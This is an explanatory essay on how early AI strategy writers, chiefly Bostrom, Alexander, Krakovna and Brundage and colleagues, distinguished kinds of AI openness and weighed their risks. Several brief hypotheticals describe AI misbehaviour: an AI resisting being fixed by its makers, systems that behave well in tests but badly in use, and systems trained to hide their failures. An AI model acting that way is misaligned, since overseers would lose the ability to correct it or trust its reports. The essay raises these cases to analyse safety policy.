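# Kinds of openness in early AI strategy writing, 2015–2018

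## What did "open" AI mean when OpenAI was founded?

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) development means giving outsiders access to what AI researchers produce. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper that circulated in 2016 and appeared in a journal in 2017, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word to mean both promptly releasing all relevant source code and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. Many researchers already did these things to some degree. Writers on AI strategy, who study how the choices of developers and governments shape the long-run effects of advanced AI, took up the subject after a group of entrepreneurs and researchers founded the non-profit laboratory OpenAI in December 2015 and promised to share its work. The founders hoped that sharing would prevent a single owner from controlling a powerful technology, but early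 critics feared that it would give the technology to the least careful people.

### What a developer can release, and what can go wrong

Most of the progress behind the dispute came from deep learning. Programmers once wrote out a procedure for each problem. In deep learning, as OpenAI (2015) explained at its launch, they design a structure that shapes itself to the data they feed it. In a program that recognises objects in photographs, for example, the algorithm is the sequence of steps the program follows, which a researcher can describe in a paper. The source code is those steps written out for a computer. The training data are the labelled photographs from which the program learns. During training, the computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program labels photographs well. The trained model is the resulting set of weights.

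A rival with the trained model and the code that runs it can use the system the same day, while a rival with only the paper must still write the code, collect the photographs and pay for the computing.

Four terms describe the dangers of advanced AI. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people whom advanced AI empowers use it for the common good, and it would remain even if engineers solved the control problem. A race is a competition to build advanced AI first, in which developers may give up safety for speed. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from modest ability to far beyond human ability so quickly that people have little time to respond.

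### How open the large laboratories already were

AI research was already partly open when OpenAI was founded. Bostrom noted that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on preprint servers, which are public websites for papers not yet published in a journal. Sometimes they also released the source code, which made it easier for outsiders to replicate a result and build on it. All four companies had developed machine learning platforms and released them under open source licences, which let anyone use and alter the code. Staff and interns also carried ideas from one employer to the next. Bostrom attributed part of this openness to hiring, because talented young researchers want to publish to build their reputations, and a laboratory that forbids it will struggle to recruit them. Companies whose AI work was closer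 to products were often more secretive.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, gave a less generous account in Fan's *Inside OpenAI* (2015), an interview from the days after the launch. Fan had pointed out that for-profit companies were also releasing their technology, such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's Torch, two software libraries for building learning systems. Karpathy corrected her that Torch was several years old and Facebook was only improving it. He called such libraries "tiny specks" of the companies' research and said that they help other people do research but are not results on which others can build. The industrial laboratories had a good record of publishing results, partly because so many of their staff came from universities, but they still kept much of their work secret and had little incentive to change that.

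### The founders' case

Brockman and Sutskever (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, introduced the new laboratory on 11 December 2015, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion committed by donors. OpenAI would "strongly" encourage its researchers, though not require them, to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reported a firmer promise, telling readers of Fortune that OpenAI would make any advances public.

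Musk and Altman made the firmer promise in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy. *Should AI Be Open?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2015), quoted its main exchanges. Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a small number. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence in time, and added that "it will just be open source and useable by everyone". People who adapted the work would not have to share their adaptations. Levy then asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Musk replied that the founders had debated the point quite a bit. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He said nothing could counteract a single immensely powerful AI if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

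The founders expressed the same fear in private, so it was not just a message for the press. In the messages collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he called a distributed future the one "that seems the safest". In his draft of the announcement, Musk wrote that the aim was to keep the power of digital intelligence from being "overly concentrated", and in February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him extreme stress.

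The argument, which is a serious one, is that AI is coming whatever any one group does, and that without intervention a few companies will control it, with incentives that differ from humanity's. Karpathy framed this to Fan in terms of expected harm, saying that even a 1% chance of some "crazy and groundbreaking" advance sounds scary if a few for-profit companies might have a monopoly on it. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) described the AI safety community as divided over openness and called the fear of concentrated power justified.

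In March 2016, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, drafted an answer for a Wired fact checker saying that many agents could keep a bad actor in check if they had "about the same capabilities". Altman's idea of a balance among many AIs depends on that condition, which would not hold if one system pulled far ahead within weeks, however widely its makers had shared earlier versions.

### Alexander's reply

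Alexander attacked this point on 17 December 2015, six days after the launch, opening with a parable. Some wealthy people in the 1920s fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they send every household instructions for building one from car parts. This prevents a monopoly, but a small mistake in assembly destroys a hemisphere, and such mistakes soon kill everyone.

Alexander then replaced Dr. Evil with two other doctors. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral does not worry about that and wants to finish first. Because testing takes years, Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good, whose lead would then leave enough time for testing. That lead disappears if Dr. Good discovers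 the basic principles and puts the work online, because Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still holding off from building anything dangerous. The pace of the whole field then depends on "the most careless person in the world".

This story ends in catastrophe only if there is a hard takeoff and the control problem is difficult. Alexander argued for a hard takeoff mainly from evolution, which took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears and only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. Perhaps researchers need only a few basic principles, and can then make AI far more intelligent by adding computing power. The control problem could be difficult because computers do what people tell them to do, which is often not what people meant. When Google Maps directs a driver over a cliff, Google fixes the program, but an AI more powerful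 than its makers might resist being fixed. Tests on a system with the intelligence of a cow might also reveal little about how its superhuman successor would behave.

Alexander conceded that OpenAI's model "makes the most sense" if these premises fail, so that AI improves slowly and people can steer it. Many roughly equal systems would then exist, and the question would be who controls them. But he still opposed openness if AI improves fast and stays obedient, because Dr. Evil would then be a real threat. His conclusion therefore depends more on the hard takeoff than on the control problem. He said little about slow progress combined with a hard control problem, where developers would have time to find faults in weaker systems and outside access might help them look.

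Alexander argued for the takeoff by analogy, and people who shared his intuition could read the historical record differently. Karpathy also thought that chimp-level AI would be about as frightening as human-level AI, because evolution went from one level to the other very quickly. But the history of AI research reassured him, because he saw fast and accelerating progress in it but no sudden breakthroughs. Alexander's confidence varied between versions of his text. In the copy posted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, he wrote that he thought we live in a world of fast and hard-to-control progress. In the version of *Should AI Be Open?* on his blog, he asks what follows if we do.

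Alexander was least convincing about the danger that moved the founders, concentrated power. He listed the forms it might take and found none of them comparable to extinction. He argued that competitors had overtaken Microsoft, that governments break up monopolies, and that if Google took over the world, its co-founder Larry Page might rule it tolerably. His complaint that the founders had never said which future they feared was fair. But a government can break up a monopoly only while the government is still the stronger party, and a reader who thinks permanent rule by one company is nearly as bad as extinction will weigh the two risks differently than Alexander did. He gave no probabilities for either risk.

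### One word for several things

On the day OpenAI launched, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same wording a day later. Alexander quoted the sentence without "safely", so he was responding to a promise with fewer conditions than the one the founders first published. The word is also missing from OpenAI's page today.

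The founders had reservations about openness from the start. In emails in 2015, Altman planned for a continuing conversation about which work to open-source and a rule requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Karpathy told Fan that OpenAI would share by default but was "not obligated to share everything", which made its name a misnomer. In the team's Reddit Q&A soon after the launch, which Futurism collected, Brockman described everything except the mission as a tactic. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote privately in January 2016 that OpenAI did not have to share its science forever. All of these exceptions depend on how dangerous a discovery is or how late it comes, rather than on whether OpenAI would be releasing a paper, a program or a plan.

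The certificate of incorporation, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), was looser still, committing the corporation to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Musk and OpenAI were still fighting over the founding promise in 2026. Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reported that Musk testified he had wanted the opposite of Google, an "open-source nonprofit". OpenAI's side answered that it had publicly removed the open source wording from the certificate in 2022, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

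Alexander's terms were no more exact. Within a few paragraphs he wrote of making AI "findings" open source, of Dr. Amoral downloading the "plans", of a "program" made universally available, and of open-sourcing "the AI". The parable of the car-part bomb works only if the instructions are enough to build the bomb. A finished program with its weights is nearly enough, because Dr. Amoral needs only a computer to run it. Findings give him much less. Karpathy told the Reddit audience that computing power, data and algorithms all limit progress, and that even with a computer from the year 2100 he would lack the data and ideas to make much of it. A published idea supplies at most one of these three things. The argument is therefore strong against releasing a nearly complete and dangerous system, but much weaker against publishing an ordinary conference paper in 2015.

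Altman's phrase "anything the group develops" also blurred these differences. The launch announcement mentions papers, posts, code and patents, but not training data or trained models. When Reddit users asked about data, the researcher Wojciech Zaremba said that OpenAI would mostly use public datasets and would otherwise press companies to release anonymised versions. By 2017 OpenAI was telling California's attorney general that it wanted to share its "plans and capabilities". Sharing these would show outsiders what OpenAI intended and how far it had got, but would not necessarily help them build anything.

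In Alexander's story, Dr. Good could publish the safety tests and keep the design private. That would not speed up Dr. Amoral, who might even run the tests. Neither Alexander nor the founders discussed that option in December 2015. It becomes clear only when one distinguishes between kinds of openness, as Bostrom did the following year when he listed source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals.

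## Which kinds of openness were told apart?

Bostrom first published his list of six kinds of openness in 2016, in a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre he directed. He used "capabilities" to mean what a developer's AI systems can do at a given time.

He also mentioned non-proprietary development in general, which concerns what people may do with knowledge rather than who has it. A company that patents a training method must publish it, but can still stop others from using it. A laboratory can therefore give up trade secrets to please researchers who want to publish, while still filing patents.

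By default, Bostrom uses "openness" to mean only open source code and open science, and most of his paper is about those two. When he warns that openness could make an AI race closer, he means publishing algorithms and programs. A reader who applied the warning to openness about safety techniques or goals would attribute to him the opposite of his view.

Each kind of openness also comes in degrees. Bostrom called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees" and pointed out that even the most open laboratories of 2016 could have been more open. For example, they could have installed webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings, or hired out their staff to groups working on similar problems.

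A vector is a list of numbers, here one for each kind of openness. A laboratory that publishes every paper but hides its plans might score 1 for science and 0 for goals, while another scores 0 and 1. Which laboratory is more open depends on how much weight each kind gets, and Bostrom proposed no weights.

### A verdict for each kind

Near the end of the 2017 version, Bostrom assessed openness about science and source code together, then openness about safety techniques, capabilities and goals in turn. He dealt with data in a note. He did not explain what a rival and an outside overseer would each gain from every kind of openness, but most of this follows from what the developer releases.

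| Kind | What the developer releases | What a rival gains | What an outside overseer gains | Bostrom's verdict | His proviso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Papers on algorithms, models and ideas | The method, which it must still turn into a working program | A chance to check the reasoning and study the risks | Good in the near term; could tighten the race around the arrival of advanced AI | If advanced AI is far off, ideas published now would probably have spread by then anyway |
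| Source code | Programs and software platforms | A working program, without the labour of writing it | The means to repeat results and test the program | As for science | As for science |
| Data | Collections of examples for training | Material for training a similar system | A chance to look for errors and gaps in the examples | Much like science and source code | Developers may need to protect privacy; many datasets suit one application and help research little |
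| Safety techniques | Control methods and analyses of risk | A cheaper way to make its own systems safe | A chance to test the methods and improve them | Seems "unambiguously good" | The release must not spill over too much into other kinds |
| Capabilities | What systems can do now, and how fast the developer expects progress | Knowledge of how close the competition is | Warning, and time to prepare or intervene | Mixed | In some models this knowledge makes a race worse |
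| Goals | Values, plans and governance structure | A better idea of whether it would benefit if the developer won | Commitments against which to judge the developer | Generally welcome | None specific to this kind |

Bostrom based these verdicts on argument rather than measurement, and called his conclusions tentative and preliminary. The verdicts roughly follow the balance between the two middle columns. He is most favourable where a release helps overseers and does little to speed up rivals. Openness about capabilities is the exception, because a rival cannot build anything from the news that another laboratory is ahead, but may still hurry in response.

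Two kinds of openness can also have opposite effects on the same outcome. Bostrom thought openness about capabilities would make it easier for a government to nationalise a leading AI project, since officials could see when and where to step in. He thought openness about science and code would make this harder by spreading the work across many groups and countries. People who want government control, or fear it, therefore have a reason to favour one kind of openness and oppose the other.

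The table has no row for trained models because Bostrom's list doesn't include them. A model's weights are produced by running a program on training data, so they are neither source code nor training data. A developer who followed the list in 2017 would have known what Bostrom thought about publishing the program and the data, but not about publishing the trained model.

Bostrom wrote that one can judge the kinds of openness separately to the extent that a developer can be open about some "without revealing much information about other dimensions", and all of these verdicts depend on that condition. If releasing one kind of information does much to reveal or advance another, the verdict on a single kind is not enough, because the developer has in effect released several at once. Bostrom treated this spillover as a matter of degree and did not estimate its size.

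Spillover can also be one-way. A skilled programmer can usually work out an algorithm from its source code, so publishing code largely publishes the science behind it. Writing the code from a paper is much harder.

### Technical and strategic information

In August 2016 Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, proposed a simpler division between technical and strategic information. Technical information, such as research papers, data and source code, helps someone else build a system. Strategic information, such as a developer's goals, forecasts, timelines and ethics board membership, reveals what the developer intends.

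The division between strategic and technical information is easy to remember, but it does not separate what is safe to share from what is dangerous. Krakovna summarised Bostrom as saying that openness about strategic information is probably beneficial in both the short and the long term, while openness about technical information is good at first and may do harm later. Safety techniques do not fit this summary, because they are technical and Bostrom wanted developers to share them. Information about capabilities does not fit either, because it helps nobody build a system, yet Bostrom's 2016 abstract had already listed it, with a "possibly", among the disclosures that might tighten the race. Krakovna did not say which category either belongs to.

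Krakovna also ranked the kinds of technical information. She argued that papers and data are more essential to research than code, and less dangerous because it is hard to reconstruct the code from them. A paper on a neural network may leave out the hyperparameters, which are settings researchers choose before training, such as how much the program adjusts its weights at each step. Finding good values can take a long time, and results can vary with the computers used.

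At the other extreme, Krakovna thought it extremely unsafe to release all the code needed to run an artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a human's. Anyone with enough computing power could run it, and it would be difficult to shut down or to keep from copying itself across the internet. But she also opposed withholding all code. A ban would be impractical because researchers share code to gain recognition and to let others replicate their results, and some code could help with safety.

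Her example was the objective function, the part of a learning program that scores how well the system is doing. A developer could publish it and withhold the optimisation code, which finds ways to raise the score. The public could see what the developer was aiming for and judge whether it represented society's values, while a rival would not learn how to achieve it. This compromise would give the public less than it seems to, because an objective function shows what the developers rewarded in training, and a trained system may end up pursuing something else.

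Krakovna thought it rather difficult to verify how much of its technical information a company shares, and to enforce complete openness or complete secrecy. She therefore suggested that the leading companies agree on guidelines for what to share in the short and long term.

### Who receives the information, and when

Krakovna's division covers what a developer might release but not to whom, and Bostrom discussed recipients only briefly. He noted that some developers might aim news about capabilities at particular audiences. Technocrats might prefer a discussion among scientific and political elites, and cite Europe's disputes over genetically modified organisms as a warning against wider debate. Supporters of direct democracy would answer that the stakes are too high to leave the matter to programmers, chief executives and government insiders.

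Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) paid much more attention to the recipient in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Their report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, companies and research groups, including OpenAI. They studied deliberate misuse of AI that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years. They did not cover races between developers, so they worried about criminals and propagandists rather than rival laboratories. One of their examples was software that imitates a particular person's voice, which could be used for both fraud and disinformation.

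Brundage and colleagues ordered technical releases by how much skill someone would need to reproduce the result. It takes the most skill to work from a vague description of an achievement, less to work from pseudocode (an outline of a program written for human readers), and the least to work from source code with trained models and tutorials. When a laboratory withholds more, a malicious user needs more skill and computing power, but this also slows down research and legitimate applications.

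Some laboratories already chose intermediate options, such as publishing an algorithm's source code without the hyperparameters that made it work well. Unlike Bostrom's list, this scale includes trained models, which it puts at the most open end. It doesn't cover goals or governance, since reproducing them takes no skill.

The group then considered ways for a laboratory to release its work other than full publication. One proposal was to assess the risks of some results before publishing them, especially in areas such as digital security, and use that assessment to decide how much to release. Another was to share dangerous results only with organisations that met certain criteria, such as good information security and willingness to accept inspections. These organisations could look for problems together, and if they found no harm in wider release, the laboratory would publish. The group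 left open whether every AI development should go through such a stage, and whether it should apply to code, papers or even informal notes.

Another proposal, central access, lets people use a system without giving them information about how it works. Customers send requests to a system that runs on the provider's computers, while the code stays private. The provider can limit how fast customers use the system and forbid malicious uses in its terms of use. Bostrom's list does not include this form of openness.

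The authors acknowledged that central access has drawbacks. It shuts out well-intentioned researchers as well as criminals, and an attacker may be able to extract the underlying model by sending it many queries. It also concentrates AI services in a few organisations. Some people at the workshop considered the concentration of power the biggest threat from AI, and the same fear had motivated OpenAI's founders.

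Delaying publication for safety had a precedent in computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly tell its maker first and publish only after the maker has had a chance to fix it. Brundage and colleagues imagined institutions that would hold back an AI result until safety measures were ready, while making sure that its discoverers still received credit. Ensuring credit would remove one of the main reasons for publishing quickly.

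They offered this as a programme for further research rather than as a policy, and they stressed the benefits of open publication. They also warned that a company might cite misuse when its real motive was commercial, and asked anyone who restricted publication to explain why in public. They did not expect secrecy to work completely, since determined and well-funded actors can obtain code through espionage. Their proposals are therefore more promising against people with few resources than against states.

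Dafoe (2018) brought governments into the discussion in *AI Governance*, a research agenda published in August 2018. Citing Bostrom and Krakovna, he asked what models exist for fully or partly closing AI research or assets such as computing power, and what the arguments are for and against each. He also asked when the state should become involved, what legal tools it could use to close a company's research, and whether a leading team could keep its lead by closing its own research. In discussing how to design institutions, he listed "what information is transmitted to whom" as a basic constitutional question, alongside who may make which decisions.

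Dafoe also returned to the idea of separating a machine's objectives from its capabilities. Krakovna had wanted to publish the objective. Dafoe suggested that separating the two could let outsiders verify what a system was for while learning fewer technical secrets. An inspector might then see things that the public and rivals could not.

Dafoe's agenda consists mostly of questions, but it includes one conditional judgement about restricting openness. He wrote that if a race is likely, and a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, the leaders should arguably prevent their capabilities from spreading. "Capabilities" here means the abilities themselves, whereas openness about capabilities, in Bostrom's sense, means telling people what a system can do, which a laboratory can do without giving anyone the system.

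In a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence*, Reddel (2020) later combined these ideas into eleven dimensions of openness. Five are technical: science, source code, data, safety techniques and development tools, such as Google's TensorFlow. Six are strategic: capabilities, organisational goals, forecasts, the composition of ethics boards, the timing of a release and its distribution. Reddel took the last two from the researchers Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya. He illustrated timing with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four versions of increasing size, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, between February and November 2019.

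The thesis fills two gaps by assigning safety techniques to the technical side and capabilities to the strategic side. It also places trained models under source code, but Reddel observed that a team can decide about its hyperparameters, code and trained model rather independently, which is a reason to give trained models their own dimension.

Timing and distribution describe how a laboratory releases the nine kinds of information and are not kinds themselves, so they apply to every row of Bostrom's list. Reddel recommended maximal openness about safety techniques, goals and ethics boards, and minimal openness about science, code, data and tools, partly out of concern that the field could become locked into full openness.

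### One laboratory and its new method

Suppose that a laboratory discovers a training method that produces equally good systems with a tenth of the usual computing power.

If a laboratory publishes the science behind a new method, rivals learn the idea but must still write the program and find hyperparameters that work, which might take them months. In the meantime, academics and regulators can study the method and look for weaknesses. Publishing the source code would remove most of the delay and let outsiders run the method. The laboratory could also release the program without its hyperparameters, or only the objective function, which might not reveal why the method is more efficient.

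The training data would matter less to rivals if the method worked on many kinds of data, because they could apply it to their own. An overseer might still want to check what data the system had learned from. Publishing a dataset of medical records could expose patients' private information while hardly affecting the race.

The condition behind Bostrom's scheme can fail for safety techniques. If the new method sometimes produced systems that behave well in tests but badly in use, the laboratory might develop a check that catches them. Publishing the check would help everyone who trains systems in a similar way. But if the check looks for a trace left by one unusual training step, a careful reader could work out what that step is, and the laboratory would have disclosed part of its science by publishing a safety technique.

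The laboratory could disclose its capabilities by announcing that it had matched its rivals' best system at a tenth of the cost. Governments would learn that many more groups might soon be able to afford such systems. Rivals would learn that the saving is possible and therefore worth looking for. Bostrom noted that being the only one to know that a technology has become feasible can be profitable, even for a short time. The laboratory would give up that advantage by making the announcement.

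The laboratory would reveal the least by being open about its goals. It could publish who must approve each use of the method, and promise to share the benefits with others, without explaining how the method works. Rivals would then have less to fear from losing, and overseers could hold the laboratory to its promise. A detailed plan might still contain a clue to the method, such as a sudden cut in the budget for computer chips.

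The laboratory could also release only a model trained with the new method. Rivals could use the model at once but could not train its successor as cheaply. Bostrom does not evaluate this choice in his list.

For each item, the laboratory can also choose an audience and a date. It might publish its goals and the safety check immediately, show the cost figures to a government, let an inspector run the code on the laboratory's own computers, and withhold the paper for a year. This plan would protect its lead only if the check did not reveal the method and the government kept the figures secret.

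## Why might sharing science and source code raise the risk?

Bostrom's warning about sharing science and source code concerns the long term. He thought almost any increase in openness was desirable from a near-term point of view. He analyzed the near-term economics first, partly because developers who care little about the distant future will base their decisions on it.

### Cheap copies and the incentive to invent

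A published algorithm is what economists call a non-rival good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Free release therefore spreads current techniques to more people at very little cost. Bostrom expected the gain to be small because so much AI research was already public.

Once there is time for new research, openness also affects how much companies invest in it. Economists in a tradition going back to Joseph Schumpeter argue that monopoly raises prices now but funds later inventions. If a law or professional norm pushed every developer to publish, each would find it harder to profit from its ideas and might spend less on research.

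Bostrom doubted that openness would remove every incentive to innovate. Copying an idea takes time, so its inventor keeps a head start. Companies also do research to keep their staff skilled enough to follow the field. Some inventors own assets that the new idea makes more valuable. For example, a mining company that learns to reach difficult ore profits from its own deposits even if other companies copy the technique. Openness would also save money that developers now spend on negotiating patents and repeating one another's work. Bostrom could not say whether a general rule of openness would speed AI up or slow it down.

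Bostrom was more confident that openness would speed progress if a single laboratory chose to publish more than its commercial interest requires. Its competitors could still keep secrets and file patents, so they would have most of their reasons to invest. A possible exception comes from a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul, in which a philanthropist's free inventions can displace so much commercial research that growth falls. On balance, Bostrom still thought this openness would plausibly speed progress, especially if the laboratory published theory or better methods rather than a free product that competes with commercial ones.

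Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, later studied how a general rule might change what a developer releases. In their game, a regulator sets a threshold on a scale of openness from 0 to 1 and a penalty for models that fall below it. One company chooses how openly to release a general-purpose model, and a second company adapts it to a specific use. Without any rule, the first company tends to close a strong model, since it can charge for access, and to partly open a weak one, since it needs the second company's improvements. Whether a higher penalty or threshold changes its decision also depends on the model's strength. But the game starts after the first company has built its model, so it leaves out Bostrom's main uncertainty about how a rule would affect research spending.

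Bostrom also had to show that faster progress would be good. He pointed to the estimated 1.2 million people who die each year in road accidents, many of whom automated vehicles might save, and to a forecast that AI-related technologies would be worth trillions of dollars a year by 2025. He took military uses, surveillance and job losses seriously, but in each case he could imagine good effects that seemed at least as likely as the bad ones, such as automated weapons killing fewer civilians. He treated job losses as another round of automation, which has made people far richer over time but has badly hurt some workers.

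He made an exception for dangerous applications, such as the code for autonomous weapons, but noted that most basic AI research has no particular application. He reached his favourable verdict by extrapolating from earlier technologies, so its reliability depends on how closely AI resembles them. In the rest of his paper, he considered AI systems so capable that they would no longer resemble those technologies.

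### Less time to prepare

Faster progress would bring advanced AI sooner and leave less time to solve the control problem. Openness might also speed up safety research, but Bostrom expected a smaller gain there, because safety researchers would probably share their work anyway. Safety work may also be harder to divide among many scattered contributors.

Suppose advanced AI is twenty years away and the safety work it requires will take nineteen. If greater openness brings advanced AI in seventeen years but shortens the safety work only to eighteen, the safety work will be finished a year too late. This outcome requires a large change in speed and the two dates to be close to begin with, and Bostrom expected a modest increase in openness to have only a modest effect on speed.

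Faster AI development also has advantages. Almost 1% of the population dies each year, so anyone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want AI's benefits soon. Advanced AI might also prevent other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, if it arrives before they do. Bostrom judged all of these effects weak compared with the effect of openness on competition.

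### What a lead is good for

If all AI developers have the same algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them can build systems close to the best. Bostrom thought the leading developer would then lose two options that might be necessary for safety.

One benefit of a lead is the option to pause. Some controls may depend on the details of the finished system, so engineers could not prepare them in advance. Bostrom imagined a system that is fully functional but needs six more months of work on its controls. A laboratory with a year's lead can do that work and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead must either skip it or let another, perhaps less careful, developer overtake it.

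The risk depends on how many rivals there are as well as how close they are. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with two rivals and 88% with twenty. Twenty developers would also find it harder than two to agree on a pause.

The leader may also need the option to accept a weaker system. In Bostrom's example, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead of its rivals can accept this until researchers find controls that slow the system less. Even if they never do, the developer might use its lead to secure a worldwide agreement against faster and more dangerous systems. If rivals are close behind, they will overtake the slow system before either can happen.

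Shared code does not remove a lead that comes from hardware. Even if everyone has the same program, a developer with a hundred times its rivals' computing power might run the slow, safe system about as fast as they run the unsafe one. A developer therefore has the most to lose from publishing if it is ahead only because of a better algorithm.

Both of Bostrom's examples also assume that safety measures cause a long delay or a large slowdown at the end of the race. If engineers can design the controls early, and the controls hardly slow the system down, losing the lead reduces safety only a little. Bostrom offered the six months and the factor of a hundred as illustrations and did not claim that either was likely.

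### Monopoly, coordination and existing powers

OpenAI's founders hoped to make it less likely that one developer would capture the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom accepted that a closer race would do this, but he worried that it would also make a singleton less likely. A singleton is a world with one coordinated decision-making body at the highest level. That body might serve a narrow group, or it might let many people shape the future together.

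Without such coordination, the world is safe only if no technology ever favours attack too strongly over defence. Bostrom imagined an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make and prohibitively expensive to guard against. The more independent groups have the technology, the more likely one of them is to release the organism by accident, for blackmail or in war. He also feared that competing owners would copy digital workers until each worker earned only the cost of running it. If a country passed laws to protect these workers, the business might move abroad.

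Bostrom judged these political effects negative overall from the standpoint of someone whose main aim is to reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction or a permanently ruined future). In a note he added that people who put the present generation first might reasonably prefer a closer race, since in a rich enough future, getting some share matters far more to a person than getting a large one.

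The effect on existing governments and elites is less clear. They can buy computing power more easily than a breakthrough, so shared code would favour them if hardware is the bottleneck. If the world already has enough hardware and lacks only a final idea, openness would favour small groups instead. Bostrom illustrated the second possibility with a model he called too simple to be realistic.

In the model, building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and researchers find each idea at a rate of *r* per researcher-year. A lone researcher who works for *y* years finds any given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−ry), and all of them with probability *p*^k. A team of *n* researchers who pool their ideas finds any given idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−rny), and all of them with probability *q*^k. The team is therefore (*q*/*p*)^k times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

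With a rate of 0.1 ideas per researcher-year, a period of five years and a team of ten, *p* is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 0.393, and *q* is 1 − e^(−5), or about 0.993. The ratio *q*/*p* is about 2.52.

| Missing ideas | Lone researcher's chance | Team's chance | Team's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 99% | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 15% | 99% | 6.4 times |
| 3 | 6% | 98% | 16 times |
| 5 | 0.9% | 97% | about 100 times |

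If five ideas are missing and other researchers then publish four of them, the lone researcher's chance of success rises from 0.9% to 39%, while the team's hardly changes. The effect is larger still for ten outsiders working separately. The chance that at least one of them succeeds rises from about 9% with five ideas missing to 99%, the same as the team's, with one missing. But a team can make a single decision to pause, while the ten outsiders would each have to choose to pause.

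Bostrom wrote that under openness a group's chance of winning might grow roughly in proportion to its size. The table shows an advantage of only 2.5 for a team ten times as large, because that team is almost certain to find a single idea within five years and its chance can't rise much further. Over five weeks its advantage would be about 9.6. The model leaves out computing power and treats all researchers as equally able. If AI systems start to supply research ideas, a group with more computers would in effect have a larger team, and richer groups would regain some of the advantage they had lost through openness.

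### Many systems with one flaw

OpenAI's founders expected many AIs to restrain the occasional bad one. Bostrom replied that many AIs might still not act in the interests of humans, just as competition among modern humans did little for the other hominid species. He also thought that systems built from the same code might share the same control flaw. For example, if ten laboratories used a published training program that mistakenly rewarded systems for hiding their failures, all ten systems might learn to hide them, in which case none would be a reliable check on the others.

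Openness could increase the number of developers while making their systems more alike. A single developer could build several AIs and balance their abilities more carefully, but those AIs might also resemble one another. Bostrom concluded that openness had an ambiguous effect on diversity.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often existing models make the same mistakes. They compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

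In the larger set, models agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often when they shared a basic architecture, and about 7 points more often when they came from the same company. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their architectures and companies differed.

AI-written programs show a similar pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote solutions to 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

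These results are a reason to doubt that many AIs would provide many independent checks, although they concern wrong quiz answers and software bugs rather than control flaws. They are weaker evidence that sharing code does harm. Models from separate companies already make the same mistakes without a common program, so keeping code secret might do little to make them different. The models may resemble one another partly because their developers read the same published research and train on much of the same text.

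### How much protection does withholding code give?

Bostrom assessed science and source code together. Krakovna considered code more dangerous, because a rival with only a paper must still reconstruct the program. Since 2016, researchers have measured how hard it is to reconstruct a program from a paper.

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the authors' code. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a similar task, asking them to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers that had released code, data and weights. The best rate was 27% for papers missing only the weights and 15% for papers missing the code.

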